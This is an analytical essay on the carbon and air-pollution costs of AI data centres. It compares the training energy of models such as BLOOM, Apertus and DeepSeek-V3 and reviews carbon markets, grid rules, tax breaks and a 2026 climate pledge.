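Location could matter too, because the same computer does more harm in Iowa than in Oregon. Virginia's electricity currently costs $11 less per MWh than Oregon's. Adding Muller's estimate of the damage would bring the cost to $187 in Virginia and $172 in Oregon, making Oregon cheaper.

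However, the $15 difference comes to only about $130 a year per kilowatt, or roughly 1% of the total cost of running the data centre. A company could ignore that if Virginia had better network connections or a site that was ready sooner. The true difference in damage may also be smaller, because the clean plants that lower Oregon's average wouldn't necessarily supply the extra demand.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, however, conclude that nudging companies to put data centres in different places would do little to reduce pollution. They attribute about 97% of the projected growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use and about 3% to changes in where data centres are.

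I don't think that conclusion follows. The calculation shows that companies aren't planning to move to much dirtier places, but not what would happen if they moved to cleaner ones. By the paper's marginal rates, moving a centre from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut its carbon emissions by 39% and its local air-pollution damage by 78%. Most centres aren't in the dirtiest region, though, so the possible reduction across the country is smaller. The paper also projects a 61-fold rise in emissions by 2030 if companies build everything they have announced, but its electricity figures imply only about a ninefold rise after 2025, and that difference needs explaining.

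Siting data centers in cleaner regions could therefore help, but less than cleaner generation, since even the cleanest region emits 0.41 tons for each extra MWh. The charge makes it fairly clear that much of AI's carbon pollution persists because companies don't pay for it, though most of its computing would continue if they did.

### Damage compared with benefits

Muller compares AI's $3.7 billion of damage with what AI might add to the US economy. The damage would equal 2.4% of the gain if AI raised gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.5%, and 12% if AI raised it by 0.1%.

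With the higher estimate of $7.9 billion, those figures become about 5% and 26%. Muller's conclusion still holds, because AI would have to add less than 0.03% to GDP before the damage cancelled the gain. The gain is the weaker part of the argument, since Muller assumes it from forecasts for 2030 rather than measuring it. GDP also leaves out some benefits to users and doesn't subtract the wear on expensive chips that soon need replacing.

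A charge like Pigou's removes only the uses of AI that are worth less than the harm they do, so even a very large total benefit wouldn't be an argument against it. Muller's comparison is a good argument against banning AI over its air pollution and carbon emissions, but it doesn't justify leaving the damage unpaid.

### Who is harmed and who gains

Economists often call a project worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never compensate them. Critics of AI's expansion object to leaving the losers uncompensated. At the November 2026 launch of a voluntary clean-power pledge, the United Nations climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that claims about future emissions savings can't excuse rising pollution now, according to Borenstein and McDermott.

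The people harmed are mostly not the ones who profit. Most of the damage comes from greenhouse gases, so it falls on people worldwide, many of them not yet born. Air pollution also travels far. Chen and colleagues find a systematic mismatch between where data centres are and where people die from the pollution. Muller finds the largest local damage in big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago.

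The industry's GDP and its damage are concentrated in different states. California accounts for 37% of the GDP of the US data-processing and hosting industry but only 2% of the damage. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's GDP. Muller assigns damage to the state where the data centre is, but most of the harm happens outside that state, so this doesn't mean North Dakotans lose five times what they gain.

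Whether the harm falls mainly on poor communities is less clear. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* argues that marginalized communities will suffer most, and cites a report that calls them "sacrifice zones". But Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that data centres aren't systematically in poorer areas. Neighbourhoods that got one in 2024 or 2025 had a median household income of about $113,000, compared with $86,000 elsewhere.

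EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* reports no significant national link between air pollution and low-income communities within a mile of these centres. Those communities do tend to have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel particles than other parts of their states, which could reflect nearby roads and industry as well as the data centres.

Neither comparison shows who bears the damage in Muller's estimate, because most of the pollution comes from power plants that may be hundreds of miles from the data centre. Finding out would require tracing the pollution to the people who breathe it and looking at their incomes.

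A charge could pay for some compensation. At $101 per MWh, it would raise up to $8 billion a year from AI's estimated 80 TWh, and less as companies switched to clean power. A government could spend the money on health care or cleaner air in the most polluted counties. It would be much harder to compensate people in other countries and future generations, who bear most of the climate damage.

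## Comparing developers who work under different constraints

Estimates of what a pollution charge would do depend on assumptions about how companies would respond. The records of developers who already work under unusual constraints provide a partial check on those assumptions. Researchers in France and Switzerland have trained large models with public money, Chinese laboratories have had too few advanced chips, and American companies have had plenty of money but not enough electricity.

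### BLOOM and the French grid

In BigScience, a year-long project, over a thousand researchers with no product to sell trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) compared BLOOM's training with that of three company models from the same period.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Electricity (MWh) | Grid (grams of CO₂ per kWh) | Emissions with overheads (tonnes) |
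|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 1,287 | 429 | 552 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 1,066 | 330 | 380 |
| OPT | Meta | 175 | 324 | 231 | 76 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | 433 | 57 | 30 |

Training GPT-3 emitted about 18 times as much carbon dioxide as training BLOOM. France's lower-carbon grid accounts for a factor of 7.5, and BLOOM's lower electricity use accounts for only about 2.5 when cooling is included for both models. Even that factor of 2.5 may be due more to newer chips than to BLOOM's public funding, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 about two years earlier.

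OPT is a closer match in size and date. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a later Meta model, removes the effect of location by assuming that all models trained on the average American grid, which emits 385 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity in the table would have caused about 167 tonnes of emissions for BLOOM and 125 for OPT, so BLOOM's advantage came entirely from where it trained.

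BLOOM lost that advantage when people began to use it. For 18 days, Luccioni and colleagues monitored a copy running on Google's cloud in a region where the grid emitted 394 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, seven times as much as France's. It answered about 558 requests an hour and used 4 Wh for each, roughly 16 times Google's later figure for a median Gemini prompt. About three-quarters of the electricity kept the model in memory, ready for requests. A service with few users spreads that electricity over fewer requests than Google can, so a small public service may use more energy per request than a large commercial one.

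*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes only 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing to the final training run, and the rest to trial models and testing. Morand and colleagues cite evidence that such preliminary training can account for at least half of a model's total. Experiments of this kind aren't limited to companies competing with one another.

Like Gopher's developers, BigScience trained too large a model on too little text. BLOOM was trained on 1.6 terabytes of text, or very roughly 400 billion tokens. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of its size would be trained on 3.5 trillion. Researchers didn't know the rule when they planned BLOOM, so the waste had little to do with profit.

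### Apertus and what it can do

Switzerland's Apertus is a more recent case. Two universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) puts the electricity for pretraining at about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), more than ten times BLOOM's. That estimate assumes that 4,096 chips drew 560 watts each for 90 days. At the same wattage, the 6 million chip-hours recorded for the main run would come to about 3.4 GWh, but this excludes restarts and failures.

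The supercomputer runs on hydropower and uses lake water for cooling, so its reported emissions are close to zero. They would be higher if counted at the marginal rate, because the hydropower could otherwise replace gas power elsewhere.

A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) described new versions that also accept images and sound. The recorded training runs used about 1.1 GWh, and the whole project used about 5 GWh.

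The larger Apertus 1.5 trails the best downloadable company models on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, it got 56% of questions right with its reasoning mode off. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters and came out in 2024, got 71%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 82% with 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 needs less than 40% as much arithmetic per token as Apertus, so anyone who chose Apertus because it was public would often use more electricity and get a worse answer.

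Apertus does better on some of its developers' priorities. The 8-billion-parameter version followed instructions more reliably than every other model of similar size that Xu and colleagues tested, including Alibaba's. It also translates into varieties of Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland, far better than comparable models.

Some of the gap in ability may come from the Swiss team's own rules. It used only openly available data, honored website owners' objections even for text that others had collected earlier, and covered over 1,000 languages. A company that ignored those limits would have had more useful text for the same electricity. Public or charitable funding doesn't by itself explain the gap, because OLMo 3.1, from the American nonprofit Ai2, scored 66% on MMLU-Pro with 32 billion parameters.

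The Swiss researchers were in less of a hurry than a company would be. When another project needed the whole supercomputer for about two weeks, they trained Apertus 1.5 at night and at weekends. Waiting lets several groups share one machine instead of each building its own, though it doesn't reduce the energy a training run takes.

### DeepSeek's efficiency

Because of American export controls, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a restricted version of the H100 made for China. V3, released in December 2024, reportedly came close to the best models of the time.

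DeepSeek and the Swiss team trained on almost the same amount of text, so we can compare the two runs fairly directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of downloadable models, estimates V3's electricity use from its reported chip-hours. It assumes that the chips drew half their maximum power and that the grid was average for China. The upper figures in the table are for chips running at full power.

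| | Apertus 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total | 70 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 70 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | about 6 million | 2.8 million |
| Operations per chip-hour | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Electricity | 3.4–5 GWh | 1.1–2.1 GWh |
| Emissions | close to zero | 550–1,100 tonnes |

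A common rule is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. For V3 that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Apertus took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, close to the team's own figure. DeepSeek-V3 needed about half as many because it is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's engineers got only slightly more computation out of each chip-hour than the Swiss team did, despite having much stronger reasons to economise. Yet DeepSeek's training run probably caused far higher emissions, because its electricity was more carbon-intensive.

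V3's efficiency is also consistent with ordinary scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that such a model should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had chosen a good design using existing methods, and other developers could use it too.

It is harder to tell whether the chip shortage caused that choice. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats DeepSeek as proof that limited compute encourages efficiency. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the stronger claim that American laboratories knew the same techniques but had reason to use more compute, because high spending on training raised their valuations and helped attract the next investor.

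This may describe how some investors behaved, but it is an argument rather than a test. Google used mixture-of-experts models in Gemini without a comparable chip shortage, and the Swiss team had a limited budget but chose a design that uses every parameter. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek try harder, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for this saving.

Efficient training also doesn't guarantee a small footprint later. DeepSeek soon turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, and such models typically use more computation per answer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* says DeepSeek showed that efficiency "can power growth", which is how a rebound effect starts.

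*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-tenth as much to operate as comparable American ones. The paper attributes this difference directly to efficiency forced by the chip shortage. But operating costs also depend on the prices of hardware, power and staff, so electricity use may not differ by the same ratio.

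### The 63-fold cost gap

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, reports a much larger figure, a 63-fold gap in training cost between American and Chinese firms. Du attributes the gap to model design, not cheaper inputs.

The 63-fold gap is between just two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, whose training costs Du puts at $340 million and $5.4 million. Of the 18 models for which Du has costs and operation counts, V3 took the fewest operations and GPT-4.5 took among the most. Almost any other pair would have shown a smaller gap.

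Du is probably right that cheap inputs don't explain this difference. GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as many operations as V3 but cost only 63 times as much, so DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much per operation:

GPT-4.5: $340 million ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ $0.90 per 10¹⁸ operations

DeepSeek-V3: $5.4 million ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ $1.60 per 10¹⁸ operations

Du also compared the average cost per operation in the two countries and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.228). With 18 models, the test could easily miss a real difference.

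Design may not explain all of the remaining difference. V3 uses about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, but even if its design saved a full factor of 18, GPT-4.5 would still have taken more than six times as many operations. OpenAI may have trained a larger model on more text. It hasn't published GPT-4.5's design, which could also be a mixture of experts.

The gap would measure efficiency only if the two models were equally capable, and Du didn't match them on ability. This matters because, under the 2020 scaling law, 115 times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about a fifth, and by less if the model is already strong. A developer who stops early can therefore get a model that seems nearly as good for a hundredth of the compute, without a better design. Companies may well be wrong to pay so much for the last improvement, but that depends on what the improvement is worth.

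DeepSeek's cost figure also covers only the final run. The company estimated $5.6 million for 2.8 million chip-hours, based on a rental price of $2 an hour. If that run was the same share of the whole project as BLOOM's, the project cost about $15 million. Du didn't measure electricity. The 63-fold gap is therefore weak evidence about how much energy a given ability needs, and the comparison with Apertus, where design saved a factor of two, is probably a better guide.

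### State-directed building in China

China's government has also tried to steer data centres away from the crowded coastal provinces. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which began in 2022, directs them towards western regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheaper. Remote sites suit work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as training and storage.

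Local governments and companies then built more data-centre capacity than customers wanted. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power. Reuters reported the same month that developers had abandoned more than 100 data-centre projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023, and that some new centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity.

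Moving a data centre can lower its footprint if the new site has a cooler climate or cleaner power. The western regions have plenty of wind and sunshine, but several also burn a lot of coal. Spencer and colleagues expect coal to supply about 20% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2030, mostly in China.

Empty capacity can cancel the benefit of a better site. Measurements of BLOOM's supercomputer show how. The system drew 200 kilowatts during training and 91 kilowatts when the servers were on but had no work. If a similar system were busy only a quarter of the time, each hour of work would come with three idle hours:

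200 + (3 × 91) = 473 kilowatt-hours

That is 2.4 times as much electricity for the same work, so the new site's power would have to emit 58% less per kilowatt-hour to keep emissions the same. Switching off the idle servers would cut the total to about 280 kilowatt-hours, but the emissions from making them would still be spread over very little computing.

State direction therefore seems to have moved much of the footprint, and may have added to it where centres stand half empty. It could still have lowered emissions compared with building everything on the coast. To find out, we would need data on the electricity use and power supply of the western centres and of the eastern ones they replaced.

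The overbuilding counts against blaming the footprint on private profit alone. It fits the rivalry explanation better, because provincial officials wanted growth and a place in a new industry, much as companies do. The cancellations show that a state can stop projects, but private investors also cancel projects that look likely to lose money.

### American companies in a hurry for power

In the United States, the scarce input is often a grid connection. Connecting a large site can take years, while building a data centre takes one or two. Spencer and colleagues describe a site in Tennessee as the largest so far to rely mainly on electricity generated on site. They don't name the owner, but the description fits the Memphis site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

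The site started in 2024 and 2025 with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines. The operator scaled them down after getting a 150-megawatt grid connection, backed by 150 megawatts of batteries, so gas was partly a way to start sooner.

Whether on-site gas is worse for the climate than grid power depends on the grid. Burning gas releases about 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity emits about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. That is within the 410 to 670 grams that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues give for extra demand on American grids, but nearly nine times the French grid's average when BLOOM was trained.

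The bigger difference may be local air pollution, because the turbines can stand close to homes. EESI cites a study, prepared for a Virginia conservation group, of gas turbines at one data centre in Loudoun County. The study estimates that the turbines would cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage each year if they emitted as many fine particles as their permit allows.

The 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas that the IEA projects for 2030 would meet only about 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand, because developers have to overbuild by 30 to 70%. A turbine is typically available 85 to 95% of the time, while data centre operators want power more than 99.99% of the time. Suppose a site needs ten turbines and each is independently available 95% of the time. All ten are available at once only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the site needs several spares.

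Spare turbines burn little fuel while idle, so 50% more capacity doesn't mean 50% higher emissions. But someone still has to make and pay for them. Spencer and colleagues estimate that on-site power costs $180 to $220 per MWh with turbines at the less reliable end of the range. Large industrial customers in Texas or Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid electricity.

A company that accepts those prices pays an extra $120 to $160 per MWh to get power sooner. Muller estimates the unpaid damage from data centres' electricity at $101. A charge of that size might not change the company's decision, which suggests that getting power quickly matters more at such sites than the lack of a charge for damage. The charge should work better where turbines are reliable and the premium for gas is smaller, or where clean power is available just as quickly.

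Developers in a hurry turn to on-site gas mainly in the United States. Only about 13 gigawatts of the on-site gas capacity planned worldwide is elsewhere. In Europe, where gas cost about three times as much as in the United States in 2025, on-site gas power would cost $190 to $300 per MWh, compared with the $150 that industrial customers pay on average. Many of the American projects may never run. EESI counts over 90 gigawatts planned or under construction, but in February 2026 three-quarters of the capacity that the IEA could track by satellite was still at the pre-construction stage.

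Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. In Europe, the electricity data-centre companies contracted for each year rose from about 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh in 2025. Technology companies buy clean power even though they aren't charged for the full environmental damage they cause, perhaps because long contracts protect them from price rises or because they have made public climate promises.

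However, 40% is a share of contracts, not of the electricity that data centres use. A company can also contract for enough solar power to cover a year's use and still depend on gas at night. The companies are buying whatever power they can get, including both renewables and gas. Spencer and colleagues project that by 2030 renewables will generate about 360 TWh for data centres and gas about 340 TWh, more than double what gas generates for them now.

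### What varied most and what varied least

Total training compute varied most. GPT-4.5 used 115 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, although some of the extra compute must have made it more capable. Carbon intensity varied about ninefold between BLOOM's grid and the Chinese average, and by more if we count the Swiss supercomputer's hydropower as carbon-free. By contrast, the PUE of the four data centres in the BLOOM comparison ranged only from 1.08 to 1.2. DeepSeek and the Swiss team also got almost the same amount of calculation from each chip-hour, although they worked under very different pressures.

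This pattern fits the view that energy per operation is largely inherent in the current generation of chips, while the power supply is not. It is weaker evidence on whether profit is responsible for dirty power. The two public models used clean electricity because France and Switzerland have clean grids, and a company could build there too. A public laboratory in a region that burns mostly coal would probably have had high emissions.

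The public developers also used far less compute than the leading companies, as we would expect if a growth imperative drives companies' compute use. But the public developers had much smaller budgets, and nobody knows whether they would have used more compute with a budget like OpenAI's.

The developers differ in several ways at once, including when they trained their models, which chips and data they used, and what the models are for. There are too few cases to separate these influences statistically. The sample is also skewed towards developers who publish their figures, which the largest companies seldom do for training.

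A better comparison would give a public laboratory and a company the same chips, training text and target score, and measure the electricity each used to reach that score, including failed experiments. It would also have to measure the electricity both models use after release. Nearly all the figures for BLOOM, Apertus and DeepSeek cover training, but most of AI's electricity now goes to inference, where companies decide how many features to switch on and how large a model answers each request.

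## What rules, charges and pledges have changed so far

Studying the effects of a new rule is closer to an experiment than comparing developers is, because mostly the same companies run the same kinds of chips in the same place before and after. If they keep developing AI with a smaller footprint, the part of the footprint that disappeared wasn't inherent.

### Virginia joins, leaves and rejoins a carbon market

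Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. Since 2021 Virginia has joined, left and rejoined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market that began in 2009 and now covers power plants in eleven eastern states. The states limit the total carbon dioxide these plants may emit and auction one allowance for each ton permitted. A coal plant needs about twice as many allowances per kilowatt-hour as a gas plant, and a wind farm needs none. Plant owners pass the cost on to their customers, including data centres, through electricity prices.

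Inside Climate News' *Virginia's Long-Awaited Return to RGGI Comes With New Challenges* reports that the state's power plants emitted about 32.7 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2020, the year before Virginia joined RGGI, and 25.5 million in 2023, its last year as a member. Emissions fell 22% during a boom in data-centre building. By 2025, two years after Virginia left, they were back up to 33.3 million tons. McGowan's *In Virginia, carbon emissions drop as data centers boom* cites an environmental policy professor who credits RGGI with the earlier fall.

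Virginia's emissions may have fallen partly because generation moved to other states, which would weaken the evidence that data centres can grow while emissions shrink. Dominion, the state's largest utility, found in its own modelling that allowance costs led it to run its plants less and buy more electricity from other states. Some of that electricity may have come from coal plants that don't need allowances. Dominion's emissions then rose from about 16 million tons in 2024 to 21.2 million in 2025. Virginia was outside RGGI in both years, so leaving the market can't explain that increase by itself.

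The charge was also very small. Allowances cost $8 to $15 a ton while Virginia was a member, according to Resources' *Virginia's Upcoming Re-entry into the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2026). At the June 2026 auction price of $35 a ton, RGGI adds slightly more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so the earlier prices added less than half a cent. It seems unlikely that such a small charge replaced a fifth of the state's fossil generation with clean plants in three years, since buying power from plants in a neighbouring state is much quicker.

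Allowance prices have since risen, partly because of data centres. *AI Boom to Add Hidden Extra Cost to Northeast US Power Bills* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that allowances jumped to $53.50 in early May, as traders expected Virginia's return to increase demand. The September auction settled at $37.65 and was the first to raise over $1 billion (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*). If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of climate damage, a price of $35 covers only about a fifth of it. That price would add less than 1% to the full cost of running an AI data centre, so it is unlikely to reduce computing.

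When data centres need more power in a market with an emissions cap, allowance prices are supposed to rise until other plants cut emissions enough to keep the total under the cap. RGGI's cap is looser than that, because states release extra allowances when prices get high and electricity generated outside the member states isn't charged. Emissions in those states have still fallen 43% from their 2006–2008 level, faster than in the country as a whole. Much of that fall came before the AI boom, and Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* reports that the market no longer cuts emissions as it once did.

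Opponents blame RGGI for driving investment away. Commonwealth Foundation's *Pennsylvania Lost $5 Billion in Energy Investment and Power Supply Under RGGI* (2026) says that developers cancelled projects in Pennsylvania while building in Ohio, which has no carbon price. The foundation campaigns against RGGI, and its $5 billion figure is for power plants, not data centres. Courts blocked the charge, so Pennsylvania never collected it. If the policy deterred developers, it did so through years of uncertainty about whether they would have to pay.

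### Europe's carbon price and the question of relocation

The European Union's emissions trading system, which started in 2005, works in a similar way but has higher prices and a much larger market. The best study of its effect on AI is *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), written for the German Environment Agency. Carbon leakage means that companies move operations or investments to places with weaker climate policy.

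Schmid and colleagues estimate that the rise in carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 accounted for about €220 million, or 11%, of the €2 billion that German data centres spent on electricity in 2022. At American electricity prices, the same centres would have paid about €750 million. The rise in carbon prices explains less than a fifth of that difference, so a company that moves to Texas for cheap power would probably have moved without that rise.

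They call 11% an upper bound, because carbon prices rose unusually fast and Germany burns a lot of coal and gas. That seems too confident. Their figures imply an electricity price of about €300 per MWh, which the 2022 energy crisis had inflated. They assume that carbon costs added €33 per MWh, which would be about a quarter of the average $150 per MWh that European industrial customers now pay. That added cost would still be only a few percent of the total cost of an AI data centre.

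The study found no earlier research that directly measured leakage from data centres. It rates the risk as moderate, based mainly on economic theory. AI companies are short of computing capacity and can pass on costs to their customers, so they have little reason to abandon a working site over its carbon price. Privacy rules also keep some data in Europe. For other industries, the study cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that leakage through trade cancels about 13% of a country's domestic emissions cuts. If data centres behaved similarly, increases abroad would cancel only a small part of the reduction.

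Industry groups are more worried. Ralf Wintergerst of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argues that if companies can't build data centres in Europe, they will build them where energy is cheaper and environmental standards are often lower (Euro Security, *Electricity Price Relief Must Also Apply to Data Centres*). Speakers at a 2025 carbon-market conference said European electricity is too expensive for the AI boom to affect the EU's emissions much (Carbon Pulse, *EU electricity prices too high to catch data centre boom*, 2025). Both arguments concern the whole electricity price, so they don't show that removing the carbon charge would bring the data centres back.

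Modelling suggests that a high enough carbon price would move a lot of data centre capacity. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) simulates PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the surrounding region. In its simulation, giving carbon costs more weight shifted about 28 gigawatts of data centres out of areas with dirty power by 2040. In *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), another modelling study, moving capacity from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54 million tonnes a year, while moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 17 million. Relocation is therefore an objection to a carbon price only when the new site has dirtier power and no comparable charge.

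### Pauses, connection rules and refusals

Singapore went further than a charge and stopped releasing land for new data centres in 2019. Data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government ended the pause in 2022 with a competition for permission to build. Applicants had to show, among other things, a PUE of 1.3 or lower, and in 2023 four operators won a total of about 80 megawatts. A second competition, for at least 200 megawatts, opened in December 2025. Applicants must have a PUE of 1.25 or lower and get at least half their power from approved green sources.

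The competitions show that companies will accept stricter conditions in return for a scarce site, but not how much electricity the pause saved, because builders could go just across the border instead. In the Malaysian state of Johor, data-centre capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 in 2024, counting planned sites, according to the research firm DC Byte. Malaysia gets around two-fifths of its electricity from coal, while Singapore generates almost all of its electricity from gas, so each megawatt that moved to Johor probably caused higher emissions. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and most of its boom came after the pause ended, so some of those data centres would have gone there anyway.

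Ireland restricted data centres' access to the grid rather than to land. In November 2021 its energy regulator told network operators to favour data centres that were outside congested parts of the grid, could generate their own power and could reduce demand when supplies were tight. The grid operator made clear that new projects around Dublin had little chance of a connection before 2028.

Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because many projects already had contracts. But annual growth in their electricity use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. A slowdown would be expected a few years after a limit on new connections, though one country's figures can't rule out other causes.

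The Irish rule was meant to protect the grid, but it may have made data centres' power dirtier. A data centre that has to supply its own electricity on demand will often choose gas, and some developers applied to join the gas network. In December 2025 the regulator required new data centres to cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power, while still providing generation or storage to match their demand. They have a grace period of up to six years to meet the renewable requirement, and it is too early for results.

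In the United States, the refusals have mostly been local. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. A blocked project can still go ahead in another form. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, partly over water, the developer kept the site outside the city limits and switched to air cooling, which needs much less water but generally takes more electricity.

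### Making large users pay for the grid

A utility that builds power lines for a data centre recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data centre never opens, or closes early, households pay for lines that nobody needs. Several US states have introduced special tariffs to prevent this.

Ohio's regulator approved one of the first tariffs for large data centres in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Virginia approved a similar tariff for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025. It starts in 2027 and has 14-year contracts.

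Ohio's rule had the largest effect of any measure here, but it probably removed mostly speculative requests for power rather than real computing. Developers often request power in several places and build in one, so they drop the extra requests first when requests become expensive. This matters for the footprint because utilities plan new gas plants based on such requests.

These tariffs charge for wires and power plants but not for pollution. By making the grid more expensive, they could even encourage developers to install their own gas turbines, unless a carbon price or permit rule also covers those turbines.

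### Tax breaks for building more

Many states charge data centres for grid costs while offering them tax breaks to attract them. By late 2025, well over 30 US states offered such incentives, usually by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. Pennsylvania's exemption cost the state $41 million in the 2024–25 financial year, and its revenue department expects the exemption to cost $517 million in 2030–31, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation or Not in Pennsylvania*. A bill to repeal the exemption died in the state Senate.

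Pennsylvania's exemption from its 6% sales tax saves a company $1,800 on a $30,000 H100. That is more than half of a charge that isn't levied, for all the damage from the chip's electricity, which would come to about $3,100 over five years. The exemption rewards buying hardware regardless of how clean the power is or how long the hardware lasts, so a company that replaces its chips after three years gets the tax break again.

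When a legislature exempts data centres from sales tax while an ordinary office pays it on its computers, it has chosen which industry should grow, and other taxpayers make up the lost revenue. Supporters can reasonably argue that sales tax should fall on consumers rather than on business equipment, and that many states exempt factory machinery too, but that reasoning supports exempting every business. Growth that depends on an exemption for data centres is a result of policy rather than of the technology itself or a free market.

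There is good evidence that the exemptions affect where companies build. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Much of it would presumably have gone to another state with a similar offer, so the exemptions may have moved far more computing than they created. Virginia gave up about $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 financial year, more than the nearly $830 million it raised from RGGI during its entire first period of membership.

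### Disclosure and the Antalya pledge

EU rules have required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and efficiency since 2024. The public sees mostly totals and averages rather than figures for each site. According to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, smaller centres remain largely untracked although they are often less efficient, and experts want stronger auditing. Reporting is hard in shared buildings, where customers run their own servers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, but they give this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

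Nobody has shown that these rules have reduced energy use. They also don't require electricity use to be broken down by type of task, which would help explain why it is growing.

The newest international measure is a voluntary pledge, the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which Türkiye launched on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate talks. Signatories promise to increase the share of clean power for AI, buy and design systems responsibly, support environmental reporting and help developing countries use AI for climate work. The main text sets no numerical target and says that its aims "create no new obligations". Governments may also select further voluntary commitments in an annex, including one to "progressively require" clean power for AI infrastructure.

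*COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that the pledge had 90 endorsers at its launch, including nine countries. South Korea was the only significant user of AI among those countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge. (allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) gives an earlier count of 80 endorsements and 271 separate commitments.) Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about the pledge. Amazon declined to comment but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If its electricity use triples over that period, Amazon could meet the target while its electricity emissions rise by 5%.

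The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), says yearly reviews until 2030 will ensure accountability. The reviews may embarrass a government that does nothing, but only if it has signed the pledge. Three weeks before the launch, the World Resources Institute had asked for firmer measures in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026).

### Charge for the damage or cap the total

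People who want binding measures disagree about what those measures should limit. Economists who favour carbon pricing want Pigou's remedy, a charge on the harm, which lets buyers decide how much computing to use. *Resources* adds that the revenue can keep such a policy popular. If Virginia returned most of the money from its emissions allowances to households, the average home's electricity bill would fall by about 8%, even after the carbon cost, partly because data centres would be paying into the fund. Popularity matters because a carbon price can be repealed, as Virginia's first attempt was. The state has now decided to refund 45% of the revenue to homes and small businesses.

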